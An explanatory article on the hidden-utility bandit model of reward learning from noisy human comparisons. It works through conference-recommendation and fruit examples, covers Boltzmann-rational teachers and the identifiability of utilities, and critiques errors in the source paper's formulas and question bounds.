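# Hidden-Utility Bandits: How an Agent Can Learn and Act on Preferences It Cannot Observe

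## What does it mean for an agent to have a utility it cannot see?

A hidden-utility bandit is a mathematical model of an agent that repeatedly faces the same choice and gets some value, or utility, each time, but cannot see how much. To find out what its choices are worth, the agent has to ask a teacher, usually a person, which of two outcomes is better. The teacher may be wrong, and asking takes time and sometimes money. Artificial intelligence researchers devised the model in 2023 to study machines that learn their goals from human judgements. People face a similar problem when they cook for guests who are too polite to complain about the food.

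*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) introduces the model with an example about fruit. An agent has two arms, or choices it can repeat. On the first turn it pulls the first arm and gets an apple, worth 8. On the second turn it pulls the other arm and gets a banana, worth 2. It sees each fruit but not its value. On the third turn, instead of pulling an arm, it asks an expert which fruit is better. The expert says apples are, and the agent pulls the first arm on every turn from the fourth onward.

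Asking the question takes a turn. Before asking, the agent has no reason to favour either arm, so a guess earns 5 on average. Afterwards, the agent earns 8 per turn. It therefore gives up about 5 once and gains 3 on every later turn, so it is ahead after two of them.

The numbers 8 and 2 are utilities, which measure how good an item is by the standard the agent is there to serve. The agent "receives" them only in the sense that they count towards its total. Freedman and colleagues also use the example of a system that recommends research papers to a student. How well the system does depends on how relevant the papers are to the student's work, whether or not it ever gets any record of that relevance.

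### The ordinary bandit, and what hiding the payoff changes

The model is a variation on the multi-armed bandit problem. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the study of this problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson. In the ordinary version, a gambler faces several slot machines, each of which pays out at random from its own fixed distribution, unknown to the gambler. The gambler pulls one arm per turn, sees the payout, and wants the largest total payout.

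The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks best so far (exploiting) has the highest expected payoff given what the gambler knows, but playing another (exploring) may reveal a better one. Collecting informative data and earning high reward therefore "become competing goals" (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, 2023).

Pure exploitation can fail even with two machines. Suppose one pays 1 with probability 0.6, the other pays 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise they pay nothing. A gambler tries each once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better machine pays nothing on its trial and the worse one pays 1. The better machine's average then stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the gambler plays the worse machine for good. Regret, the loss compared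 with always making the best choice, then grows by 0.1 per turn. Good algorithms avoid this. One family does so through optimism, which means playing the arm that could still turn out to be best and using the payouts to correct the guess. The best achievable regret over T turns with A arms grows in proportion to √(AT), so a hundred times as many turns brings only ten times the regret, and the average loss per turn shrinks towards zero.

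This kind of learning fails when the payoff is hidden. By pulling an arm many times, the agent can still learn what the arm produces and how often, but not what those products are worth. In the fruit example, an agent could pull both arms a million times and know for certain which gives apples, yet still not know whether to prefer apples. Optimism does not help either, because an agent that pulls an arm in the hope that bananas are valuable never sees the low payoff that would correct it. If the agent never asks and has no other evidence of what the fruits are worth, its expected regret stays at 3 per turn.

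In an ordinary bandit problem, the gambler explores and earns with the same pull. In a hidden-utility bandit, the agent still earns utility by pulling an arm and learns how often each arm produces each item, but it learns something about what the items are worth by asking, which earns nothing.

### Learning from answers that may be wrong

The teachers in the model give preference comparisons rather than utilities. Shown two items, a teacher names the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers to a question than to write an ideal one.

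People also make mistakes, and they make more of them when the two items are close. The usual way to express this is to treat the teacher as Boltzmann-rational. If U(i) and U(j) are the utilities of items i and j, the probability that the teacher prefers i is

$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta U(i)}}{e^{\beta U(i)} + e^{\beta U(j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where Δ = U(i) − U(j) is the utility gap and β, the rationality parameter, is a number from zero upwards for how reliable the teacher is. The second form follows from dividing top and bottom by the first exponential, and it shows that only the gap matters. Adding 100 to the worth of every item would leave every answer as likely as before.

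When the gap Δ is 2, a teacher with β = 0 picks the better item with probability 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the same as a coin flip. At β = 0.5, the product βΔ is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. At β = 5, the product is 10 and the teacher errs about once in 22,000 answers. A larger gap also makes the teacher more accurate. Between the apple and the banana, where the gap is 6, the β = 0.5 teacher picks the better item with probability of about 0.95.

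Freedman and colleagues concede that the formula leaves out much about how people decide, but defend it for getting the effect of close comparisons right. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers some recent support. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The formula predicts a difference in this direction, but with only 46 comparisons in one group and 29 in the other, it could be due to chance.

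Because answers are unreliable, the agent should not simply believe them. Instead it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of affairs, and revises it by Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the answer, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that apples are better by 2 and that bananas are better by 2, and the β = 0.5 teacher says apples. The first possibility made that answer 73% likely and the second made it 27% likely, so the belief in apples moves from 0.5 to 0.73. A second vote for apples takes it to 0.88. A vote for bananas instead would take it back to 0.5. One answer from the β = 5 teacher would settle the matter for practical purposes, and no number of answers from the β = 0 teacher would move the belief at all. (The arithmetic treats each answer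 as a fresh draw, which is generous when the same person hears the same question twice in a row.)

The agent must still decide how to act on its belief. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a state of the world that the agent cannot fully see, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward that depends on state and action, and a rule for what the agent observes after acting. A solution is a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action given everything observed so far. In Freedman and colleagues' POMDP, the hidden state is the worth of each item and how often each arm produces it. The actions are pulling an arm or asking a teacher, and the observations are the items and the teacher's answers.

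The agent's actions don't change this state. If an apple is worth 8 before the agent asks a question, it is still worth 8 afterward, and the answer changes only the agent's belief. This makes the problem simpler than most POMDPs, in which the state can change as the agent acts, as when a robot moves while trying to work out where it is. The problem is still hard because a question's value depends on how the answer will change the agent's later actions, and a planner has to look ahead through many possible answers to estimate it. Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute.

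### One teacher or many

The practical setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots. In the standard sequence, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a language model first learns to imitate answers that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which is the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, links the scores to the annotators' choices.

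By using a single β for everyone, the developers treat thousands of answers from many annotators as if they came from one person with one level of reliability. Freedman and colleagues call this the single-teacher assumption and say that almost all deployed systems still rely on it. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, likewise write that standard reward modelling often treats pooled comparisons as evidence of one shared preference function and disagreement as random variation.

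The assumption can lead a learner to choose the wrong arm. Suppose half the answers come from a teacher with β = 5 and half from one with β = 0, and three items are worth 0, 0.5 and 2. Against the worthless item, the pooled answers favour the 0.5 item 71% of the time and the 2 item 75% of the time. A learner that applies the formula with a single β to these percentages concludes that the second gap is about 1.2 times the first, when it is actually four times. The learner still ranks the items correctly, but its error about the gaps matters when arms produce mixtures of items. An arm that gives the 2 item half the time and the worthless one otherwise is worth an average of 1 per pull, twice as much as an arm that always gives the 0.5 item. A learner that has only these pooled comparisons would choose the second arm.

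Real teachers often differ in their judgments. Freedman and colleagues cite three papers from 2020 to 2022 for the claim that annotators and researchers disagree 23% to 37% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. The low end matches *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries. The high end comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which found about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers at the AI company Anthropic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured how often labelers agreed with each other, and found 73% agreement among those who produced the training data and 77% in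 a separate group.

These figures are old for this field, and they are weaker evidence of differing preferences than they seem, because two people with identical preferences and identical reliability will also disagree when one of them errs. If each picks the better item with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 77% when p is about 0.87 and 63% when p is about 0.755. A single canonical teacher, asked everything twice, could therefore produce the whole range. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own earlier choices only 68% of the time. The figures also don't show that experts are more consistent, since the researchers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 73% of the time, no more often than the labelers agreed with the researchers.

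Better evidence that teachers vary comes from looking at annotators individually. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme, relative to random answering. Most were more consistent than chance, and they differed by degree rather than splitting into a good group and a bad one. This roughly fits a model that gives each teacher a separate β. However, when Stiennon and colleagues tried acting on such differences by excluding workers with lower agreement rates, it did not help. Some disagreement may also come from people wanting different things rather than from error, a possibility that the hidden-utility bandit sets aside by giving all its teachers the same utility function.

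### Where the model came from

Two earlier papers lead up to the model. In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), Daniels-Koch and Freedman objected that existing RLHF algorithms treat all evaluations as draws from one distribution and so cannot take advantage of differences in expertise. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), Barnett, Freedman, Svegliato and Russell let a learner choose among teachers whose error rates it knew in advance. That learner had no arms to pull, so it gave nothing up by asking. The hidden-utility bandit adds arms, so the agent must choose between asking a teacher and pulling an arm.

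Rachel Freedman, Justin Svegliato, Kyle Wray and Stuart Russell, three of them at the University of California, Berkeley, released the work in October 2023 as a preprint, *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Freedman was a doctoral student, described a talk on the work in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024). In the talk, Freedman named three problems with RLHF: wrong models of how people choose, teachers with unequal knowledge, and the difficulty of combining different people's preferences. The new method addresses the problem of teachers' unequal knowledge.

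The revised paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2026. Its title replaces the preprint's "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" with "Reward Learning". The broader term fits because the teachers in one of the paper's two applications are COVID-19 tests rather than people. The revision also adds bounds on how many questions an agent needs to ask.

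## How is the hidden-utility bandit defined?

Freedman and colleagues define a hidden-utility bandit by seven parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{C}, \beta, F, Q, \gamma \rangle$$

In one example of a hidden-utility bandit, a system recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. Papers come in three types, some more relevant to the student's research than others. Each day the system either recommends one of three conferences, from which the student reads one paper, or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper.

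| Part | Meaning | In the example | Does the agent know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{I}$ | The items | Application, benchmark and theory papers | Yes |
| $\mathcal{U}$ | The utility function, which gives each item a number between a fixed minimum and maximum | 8, 5 and 1 | No |
| $\mathcal{C}$ | The arms, each with a fixed probability of producing each item | The conferences ICLR, ICML and AAAI | It knows the arms but not the probabilities |
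| β | The rationality parameters, one per teacher | 0, 0.01 and 50 | Yes |
| F | The query costs, one per teacher | 0, 0 and 0 | Yes |
| Q | The query profile, which gives the probability that a question will be about each pair of items | All three pairs equally likely | Yes |
| γ | The discount factor, which makes later utility count for less | 0.99 in the simulations | Yes |

The conferences are real, but Freedman and colleagues chose the relevance scores and the mix of papers at each conference arbitrarily.

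A teacher in this model has only two attributes, a rationality parameter β and a cost. The agent formally chooses a value of β when it decides whom to ask, so two teachers with the same β and cost are interchangeable.

The cost of a question is in the same units as utility, so the agent can weigh them against each other. Freedman and colleagues are inconsistent about its sign: the definition adds costs to the agent's total, the POMDP subtracts them, and the tables list them as negative numbers. From here on, a cost is a positive number that the agent subtracts. In the conference example, the cost of asking any of the three professors is zero, so a question only uses up a turn.

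### What the agent sees and what it tries to maximise

The agent takes one action per step. When it pulls an arm, it sees the item produced but not the resulting utility, as in the fruit example. When it asks a teacher, it sees which two items the teacher compared, which one the teacher preferred, and what the question cost. It never sees the utility function or the arms' probabilities directly.

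Suppose the system recommends ICML on the first day, and the student reads a benchmark paper. On the second day it asks Professor 3, whose β is 50, and the professor says that application papers are better than theory papers. On the third day it recommends ICLR, and the student reads a theory paper. The system has earned 5, 0 and 1 on the three days, but it has observed only the 0. It has to learn from one benchmark paper from ICML, one theory paper from ICLR and one answer from a very reliable professor.

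The agent's objective is to maximise the expected discounted sum of utilities,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t u_t\right]$$

where $u_t$ is the utility of the item if the agent pulls an arm at step t, and minus the cost of the question if it asks a teacher. With γ = 0.99, utility earned tomorrow counts for 99% of utility earned today, and utility earned 69 days from now counts for about half. The three days above come to 5 + 0 + 0.9801 × 1, or about 5.98. Accurate beliefs count for nothing in this sum. They help only if they lead the agent to pull better arms.

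The expectation must average over all the utility functions and paper mixes that the agent considers possible, as well as over which paper turns up and what a professor answers. If it covered only the papers and answers, the agent would have no reason to learn. The best policy in the example would be to recommend ICLR every day without asking anyone, since ICLR is in fact the best conference. The seven parts include the sets of possible utility functions and mixes but no probabilities over them, so anyone solving the problem must also give the agent a starting belief.

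Freedman and colleagues say that their model strictly generalises the ordinary multi-armed bandit. This is true if the agent is allowed to start out certain of the utility function. Seeing an item is then equivalent to seeing its payout, so the agent has no use for teachers and faces an ordinary bandit with finitely many possible payouts, because there are finitely many items.

### Why the order of the items is not enough

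The value of an arm is the average utility of what it produces, weighted by how often it produces each item:

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \mathcal{U}(i)\, \mathcal{D}^k(i)$$

where $\mathcal{D}^k(i)$ is the probability that arm k produces item i. For ICLR this is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6. The table gives the mixes and expected values that Freedman and colleagues use, and in the last column the values if application papers were worth 6 instead of 8.

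| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected value | Expected value if application papers were worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Suppose the system has learned the mixes and also has the correct ranking of paper types, with application papers best, benchmark papers second and theory papers worst. It can then rule out AAAI, which has the same share of application papers as ICML but has theory papers in place of most of ICML's benchmark papers. It still can't choose between ICLR and ICML, because ICLR offers mostly the best type with some of the worst, while ICML offers mostly the middle type. If an application paper is worth 8, ICLR is ahead by 1.0. If it is worth 6, ICML is ahead by 0.2, even though the ranking is the same.

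If a is the utility of an application paper, the two conferences are equally good when 0.8a + 0.2 = 0.2a + 4, so 0.6a = 3.8 and a is about 6.33. ICML is the better choice when a is between 5 and 6.33, and ICLR is better when a is higher.

In terms of utility gaps, ICLR's lead over ICML is 0.6 times the gap between application and benchmark papers, minus 0.2 times the gap between benchmark and theory papers. ICLR is therefore better whenever the first gap is more than a third of the second. The gaps are 3 and 4 in the original example, where ICLR is better, and 1 and 4 in the variant, where ICML is better. The system needs to know roughly how the two gaps compare, but not that an application paper is worth exactly 8.

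The ranking also depends on the mix of papers at each conference. With utilities of 8, 5 and 1, ICLR would fall behind ICML if fewer than about 66% of its papers were application papers and the rest were theory papers.

Recommending ICLR every day from the start yields a discounted utility of 6.6/(1 − 0.99) = 660, while recommending ICML every day yields 560, so a permanent mistake loses 100. Spending the first day on a question and recommending ICLR every day after that yields 0.99 × 660, or about 653. If a single question were enough to determine which conference to recommend, the agent would give up 6.6 in utility by asking it and avoid the loss of 100.

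None of the three professors can settle with one answer whether the gap is 3 or 1. Professor 3 will prefer application papers to benchmark papers practically every time in either case, so those answers reveal the order but almost nothing about the size of the gap. Professor 1 answers at random. Professor 2, with β = 0.01, prefers application papers 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25% of the time if it is 1. Detecting that difference would take a very large number of answers.

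In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove more generally that no algorithm that has only records of which answer is better can always pick the best language model, whatever the preferences and available models. For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another gives slightly better answers on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but if the correction is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

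The hidden-utility bandit avoids this result because its teachers make mistakes at a rate that depends on the gap, so repeated answers give information about its size. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real choices work this way. People almost always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and they almost always choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. A learner using the Boltzmann formula would conclude that the two improvements are about equally important.

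This seems right to the extent that a difference can be easy to see without mattering much. Whitfill and Slocum propose instead asking people how much they would pay for an improvement. They found that a model trained on such answers predicted further ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. But the first model had the advantage of being trained on the kind of answer it had to predict, so this result is weaker evidence against the Boltzmann formula than the spelling example. In any case, the teachers in a hidden-utility bandit can only compare items, so the agent can't ask them how much better one is than another.

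### What the definition assumes

All the teachers share one utility function, so the professors all mean the same thing by "relevant". Because β cannot be negative, the worst professor is one who answers at random. The model cannot represent a professor who reliably prefers theory papers because they love theory. An agent that treated such a professor as a β = 50 teacher would become confident in the wrong order. Freedman and colleagues leave the case of teachers with differing values to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

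Each teacher is also equally reliable on every subject and every day, so a professor has no specialism, never tires, and never improves with practice. Liu and colleagues call a single fixed β restrictive, since an annotator may be very reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. For example, a theorist might easily tell which theory papers would help the student but struggle to judge papers about benchmarks.

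The agent knows every β from the start. Freedman and colleagues consider this unrealistic and give a method for estimating β from teachers' answers. They also mention treating β as another hidden quantity that the agent learns as it goes, but this makes the problem harder to solve. With ten candidate values for each of three teachers, the agent would have 1,000 times as many possible states to consider.

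The utilities and each conference's mix of papers stay fixed. The student's tenth theory paper is worth as much as the first, and reading application papers does not make the student like them more. Utility also depends only on a paper's type, so every application paper is worth exactly 8, regardless of its quality.

Teachers answer only when the agent asks them. A professor who notices that the system has recommended AAAI every day for a month cannot object, and professors cannot choose their answers to influence what the system does next. These limits are the main difference from the assistance game, a more general model in which a person and a machine share the person's goal but only the person knows it. Freedman and colleagues describe the hidden-utility bandit as an assistance game with several teachers whose behaviour is fixed in advance. Because only the agent makes decisions, an ordinary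 POMDP can describe its problem.

Finally, the agent picks the teacher but not the question. The query profile supplies a random pair, so a system that needs a professor to compare application papers with benchmark papers will take three questions on average to get that pair. The agent also has to choose the teacher before it sees the pair. In the earlier *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, the pair came first, so the learner could choose a teacher to suit it, such as a noisier one for a comparison whose winner was already clear.

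Freedman and colleagues use random pairs to study the choice of teacher by itself, and note that other query profiles could replace this one. A better profile could make useful pairs more common, but the agent still would not be choosing each question based on what it had learned. To do so, it would need a separate action for every combination of teacher and pair, which in the conference example means nine kinds of question instead of three. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) takes this approach, selecting comparisons and teachers together and letting each teacher's reliability vary with the subject. It aims to estimate the reward accurately and then learn a good policy from that estimate, so its learner does not have to give up a day of recommendations to ask a question.

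## How are utilities recovered from answers, and how many answers does it take?

An agent can estimate a utility gap from a teacher's error rate by inverting the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a fourth professor, with β = 0.5, joins the conference example and prefers application papers to benchmark papers in 82 of 100 comparisons. According to the formula, the probability P of that preference is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), so 1/P − 1 equals e^(−βΔ). Taking logarithms and dividing by −β gives

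$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

With P = 0.82, the expression in brackets is about 0.22 and its logarithm is about −1.52. The estimated gap is therefore 1.52/0.5, or 3.03, compared with a true gap of 3.

The inversion fails for Professor 1 because β is 0, which would require dividing by zero. It also fails for Professor 3, whose unanimous answers would make P equal to 1 and the estimated gap infinite.

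Even with a suitable teacher, the formula magnifies errors in P more when P is far from 50%. For the β = 0.5 professor, misjudging P by one percentage point shifts the estimated gap by about 0.08 if P is near 50%, but by about 0.7 if P is near 97%. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, prove a bound on the number of answers a learner needs. The bound is lowest when the answers to every question split about evenly, and it grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, so halving ε quadruples the bound. They find it odd that the most similar pairs, which split answers most evenly, should be the most useful, and suspect a limitation of the choice model.

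### The naive algorithm

Freedman and colleagues build their simplest method on this formula. Each morning for the first T days, the system tosses a fair coin. On heads, it recommends a random conference and records which type of paper the student reads. On tails, it asks a random professor to compare a random pair of paper types and records the answer. After T days, it estimates each conference's mix of paper types from the shares it observed. It also converts the answers of one professor, chosen in advance, into utility gaps between types. It then assigns the lowest possible utility to the worst type and adds the gaps to get the other utilities. From then on, it recommends the conference with the highest estimated value.

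The estimates converge to the true values as T grows. With three conferences, three professors and three pairs, the system recommends each conference about T/6 times and gets each professor's answer on each pair about T/18 times. Both counts grow without limit, so by the law of large numbers the observed shares approach the true probabilities. The formula is continuous wherever P lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the estimated gaps also approach the true gaps.

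This argument needs conditions that the published theorem omits. The chosen professor's β must be positive, the questions must link every item to the worst one, and the worst item must have the lowest possible utility. The theorem also gives no guarantee for any particular T. After 180 days the system has about ten answers per pair from its chosen professor, and if those answers happen to be misleading, it will permanently recommend the wrong conference.

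The algorithm also wastes information by ignoring the other professors' answers and by estimating each item's gap above the worst item from direct comparisons alone. Gaps add up, so the gap of 7 between application and theory papers is the sum of the gaps of 3 and 4 on either side of benchmark papers. With 100 answers per pair from the β = 0.5 professor, estimating the large gap directly gives a standard error of about 1.2, while adding the estimates of the two smaller gaps gives about 0.8. Drago and colleagues show that a chain of N − 1 pairs, each linking one item to the next, is enough to recover all the gaps among N items.

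A better estimator would use every answer. Liu and colleagues describe the standard method, maximum likelihood, which picks the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. With several teachers, the calculation multiplies each utility gap by the β of the teacher who gave the answer. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* uses Bayes' rule instead, and includes a theorem that the learner's belief converges on the true reward if every teacher's β is positive and finite.

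### An error in the rescaling

The last step of the published algorithm contains a mistake. If y is the worst item, the utility of any other item i should be its gap above y plus the lowest utility, $u_{\min}$. Freedman and colleagues instead print

$$\hat{\mathcal{U}}(i) = \frac{u_{\max}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\,\Delta_{iy} + u_{\min}$$

The fraction equals 1 only when $u_{\min}$ is zero. In the conference example, where utilities run from 1 to 8, it is 8/7. Even if the gaps were known exactly, the algorithm would estimate utilities of 9 for application papers and about 5.6 for benchmark papers, when the true utilities are 8 and 5.

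This usually doesn't affect which arm the agent picks, because multiplying every gap by the same positive factor doesn't change the arms' ranking. It does matter when comparing the estimated utilities with the true ones or with the cost of a question. If all utilities were negative, say from −8 to −1, the fraction would be −1/7 and the algorithm would reverse the ranking.

### What the answers leave open

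A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would reveal it. Utilities are not identifiable from comparisons alone, for two reasons.

Answers depend only on the gaps between utilities, so they don't reveal the overall level. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that comparisons still determine the best policy in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, where adding a constant to the value of every course of action doesn't change which is best. In a hidden-utility bandit the level does matter, because asking a question earns zero whatever the items are worth. If every paper were worth 100 more, recommending ICML forever instead of ICLR would still lose 100 in discounted utility. But a day spent on a question would lose 106.6 instead of 6.6, which is more than the mistake it might prevent would lose.

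The other is that answers depend on β and the gap only through their product. If the papers are worth 8, 5 and 1, a professor with β = 0.5 prefers application to benchmark papers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. If they are worth 16, 10 and 2 and β is 0.25, the product is still 1.5 and the probability is the same. The products for the other two pairs are also unchanged, so the agent can't distinguish the two cases however many answers it gets. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in games, where a very rational player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic player with a lot at stake. Pitis (2026) concludes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that any claim about the right value of β is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

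Adding more teachers does not resolve this ambiguity in scale. If two teachers answer the same questions, their answers show how many times more reliable one is than the other, but doubling all the utilities and halving both β values would still leave the probability of every answer unchanged. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) proves this for language models that act as judges, each with its own reliability. The judges' answers determine the reliabilities only up to a common scale, and only if the items differ in quality, since all judges look random when the items are equally good.

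The agent can remove the ambiguity in scale if it knows β for at least one useful teacher. It can also do so if it knows the range of utilities and knows that the best and worst items lie at its two ends. It can then set

$$\hat{\mathcal{U}}(i) = u_{\min} + (u_{\max} - u_{\min})\,\frac{\Delta_{iy}}{\Delta_{xy}}$$

where x is the best item. An error in β would multiply both gaps by the same factor, which cancels. This may be close to what Freedman and colleagues intended, since their algorithm finds x and then never uses it.

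A researcher can also impose a scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights in its reward function to be nonnegative and add up to 1, which leaves only one possible combination of weights and β if the comparisons vary enough. This works for predicting choices, but it does not show how a benchmark paper compares with a fee of $10, which an agent needs to know if it pays for questions but not if it only has to pick an arm.

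Learning utility gaps from a teacher's errors depends heavily on the assumption that β is the same for every pair. Suppose the fourth professor instead pays more attention to some comparisons than others, with β = 1.5 for application against benchmark papers, 0.5 for benchmark against theory papers, and 0.7 for application against theory papers. If application, benchmark and theory papers are worth 6, 5 and 1, multiplying each utility gap by its β gives 1.5, 2 and 3.5, the same as with utilities of 8, 5 and 1 and a constant β of 0.5. The answers would look the same, but ICML would now be the better conference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if attention can vary freely by pair, any utilities that put the items in the right order can fit the data. More answers, a larger model or a Bayesian prior won't recover the true utilities without some further restriction on attention.

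### Estimating a teacher's reliability

Freedman and colleagues estimate β by running the formula the other way. If item j is better than item i, and a teacher picks the worse item i with probability P, then

$$\hat{\beta} = \ln\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right) = \beta\,\bigl(\mathcal{U}(j) - \mathcal{U}(i)\bigr)$$

so the estimate is β multiplied by the gap. Using the same pair for every teacher puts all the estimates on the same scale. For example, if one professor picks the worse paper type 18% of the time and another picks it 38% of the time, the estimates are 1.52 and 0.49, and the first professor's β is about 3.1 times the other's. If the agent also knows that the gap is 3, it can divide by 3 to get actual β values of about 0.51 and 0.16.

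To test the method, the researchers simulated two teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1, let an agent act at random for 1,000 steps, and estimated both β values from the teachers' answers. They then rescaled the estimates so the larger equalled 1. The mean squared error across 100 simulations was 0.061, from which they conclude that the procedure is accurate.

The test suggests that the method can tell a good teacher from a nearly random one, but it doesn't show that the method can measure how random the worse teacher is. Rescaling makes the estimate for the better teacher exactly right whenever the agent ranks the two teachers correctly, so most of the error probably comes from the estimate for the worse one. The square root of the squared error, 0.061, is about 0.25, which is 25 times the worse teacher's true value of 0.01. Guessing zero for that teacher would have given a squared error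 of only 0.0001. This matters if the agent uses the estimate, because the inversion formula divides by β, and an estimate of 0.25 instead of 0.01 would make every inferred gap 25 times too small.

Freedman and colleagues also use the method to set β for the three COVID-19 tests in their vaccine example. They treat a test's sensitivity (the share of infections it detects) as the probability that it ranks a healthy patient above an infected one. They publish values of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. If the two patients' utilities differ by 1, these values give accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%, which are plausible sensitivities. But the utilities in the example run from 0.5 to 8, a gap of 7.5. At that gap, the survey would be right 94% of the time, the antigen test would err about once in 20,000 comparisons, and the PCR test about once in 190 million.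 They seem to have left out the final division by the gap, which would have given values of about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.34. If the simulation used the printed values, its tests were far more accurate than real ones.

### The published bounds on the number of questions

The upper and lower bounds in the revised paper are both unsound as printed. They use p, the worst-case probability that a teacher answers correctly, and κ, the agent's target confidence.

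The upper bound on the number of questions the agent needs is r(1 − p)/(pκ), where r is the number of correct answers required to learn the utilities. With r = 10 and p = 0.8, the bound is 5 questions for 50% confidence (κ = 0.5) and about 2.6 for 95% confidence (κ = 0.95). But higher confidence should not require fewer questions, and getting ten correct answers takes at least ten questions.

There are two mistakes here. The expression r(1 − p)/p is the average number of wrong answers that come before the tenth correct one, when the average number of questions is r/p. The proof also puts the desired probability of success where the permitted probability of failure belongs. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds t with probability at most its average divided by t. If δ is the acceptable probability of failure, the agent therefore has enough questions when

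$$t \geq \frac{r}{p\,\delta}$$

For ten correct answers at p = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives 250 questions. It is valid but very loose, since an exact calculation shows that 16 are enough.

Even the corrected version has a conceptual problem, because no fixed number of correct answers is enough to learn the utilities. A teacher who never errs could give a million correct answers without revealing the size of any gap between utilities. The agent needs an accurate estimate of how often a teacher errs, and wrong answers contribute to that estimate as much as right ones.

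The lower bound is on the number of questions needed to get at least one correct answer on every pair. For each pair, the proof derives the condition (1 − p)^t p ≥ κ and takes logarithms to get t ln(1 − p) ≥ ln(κ/p). It then divides by ln(1 − p), which is negative, without reversing the inequality, so what should be an upper bound on t becomes a lower bound. With p = 0.8 and κ = 0.95, the published lower bound for three items is −0.3 questions.

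The correct calculation is short. The probability that n answers about a pair are all wrong is (1 − p)^n, and it is no greater than δ when

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

At p = 0.8 and δ = 0.05 this is 1.9, so two questions are enough for one pair. To cover all three pairs at once, the agent can divide δ by three, which raises the number to three questions per pair, or nine in all.

Freedman and colleagues add that their bounds are informative only if p is above one half, and that this holds if at least one teacher is better than random and at least one pair has a positive gap. But they define p as the minimum over all teachers and pairs, so every teacher would have to be better than random and every pair would need a positive gap. In their conference example, Professor 1 answers at random, so p is exactly one half.

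### Not knowing which answer is right

A correct answer helps an agent little if the agent can't tell that it's correct. If a professor says "application" once and "benchmark" once, one of the answers is correct, but the agent has learned nothing about which one. It has to keep asking until it has heard one answer clearly more often than the other.

If the agent goes with the majority of n answers, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a wrong verdict to at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). This is no greater than δ when

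$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

The table shows the difference at 95% confidence for one pair.

| Probability that an answer is correct | Questions to get at least one correct answer | Questions for a correct majority, by the formula | Smallest number that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 55% | 4 | 600 | About 270 |

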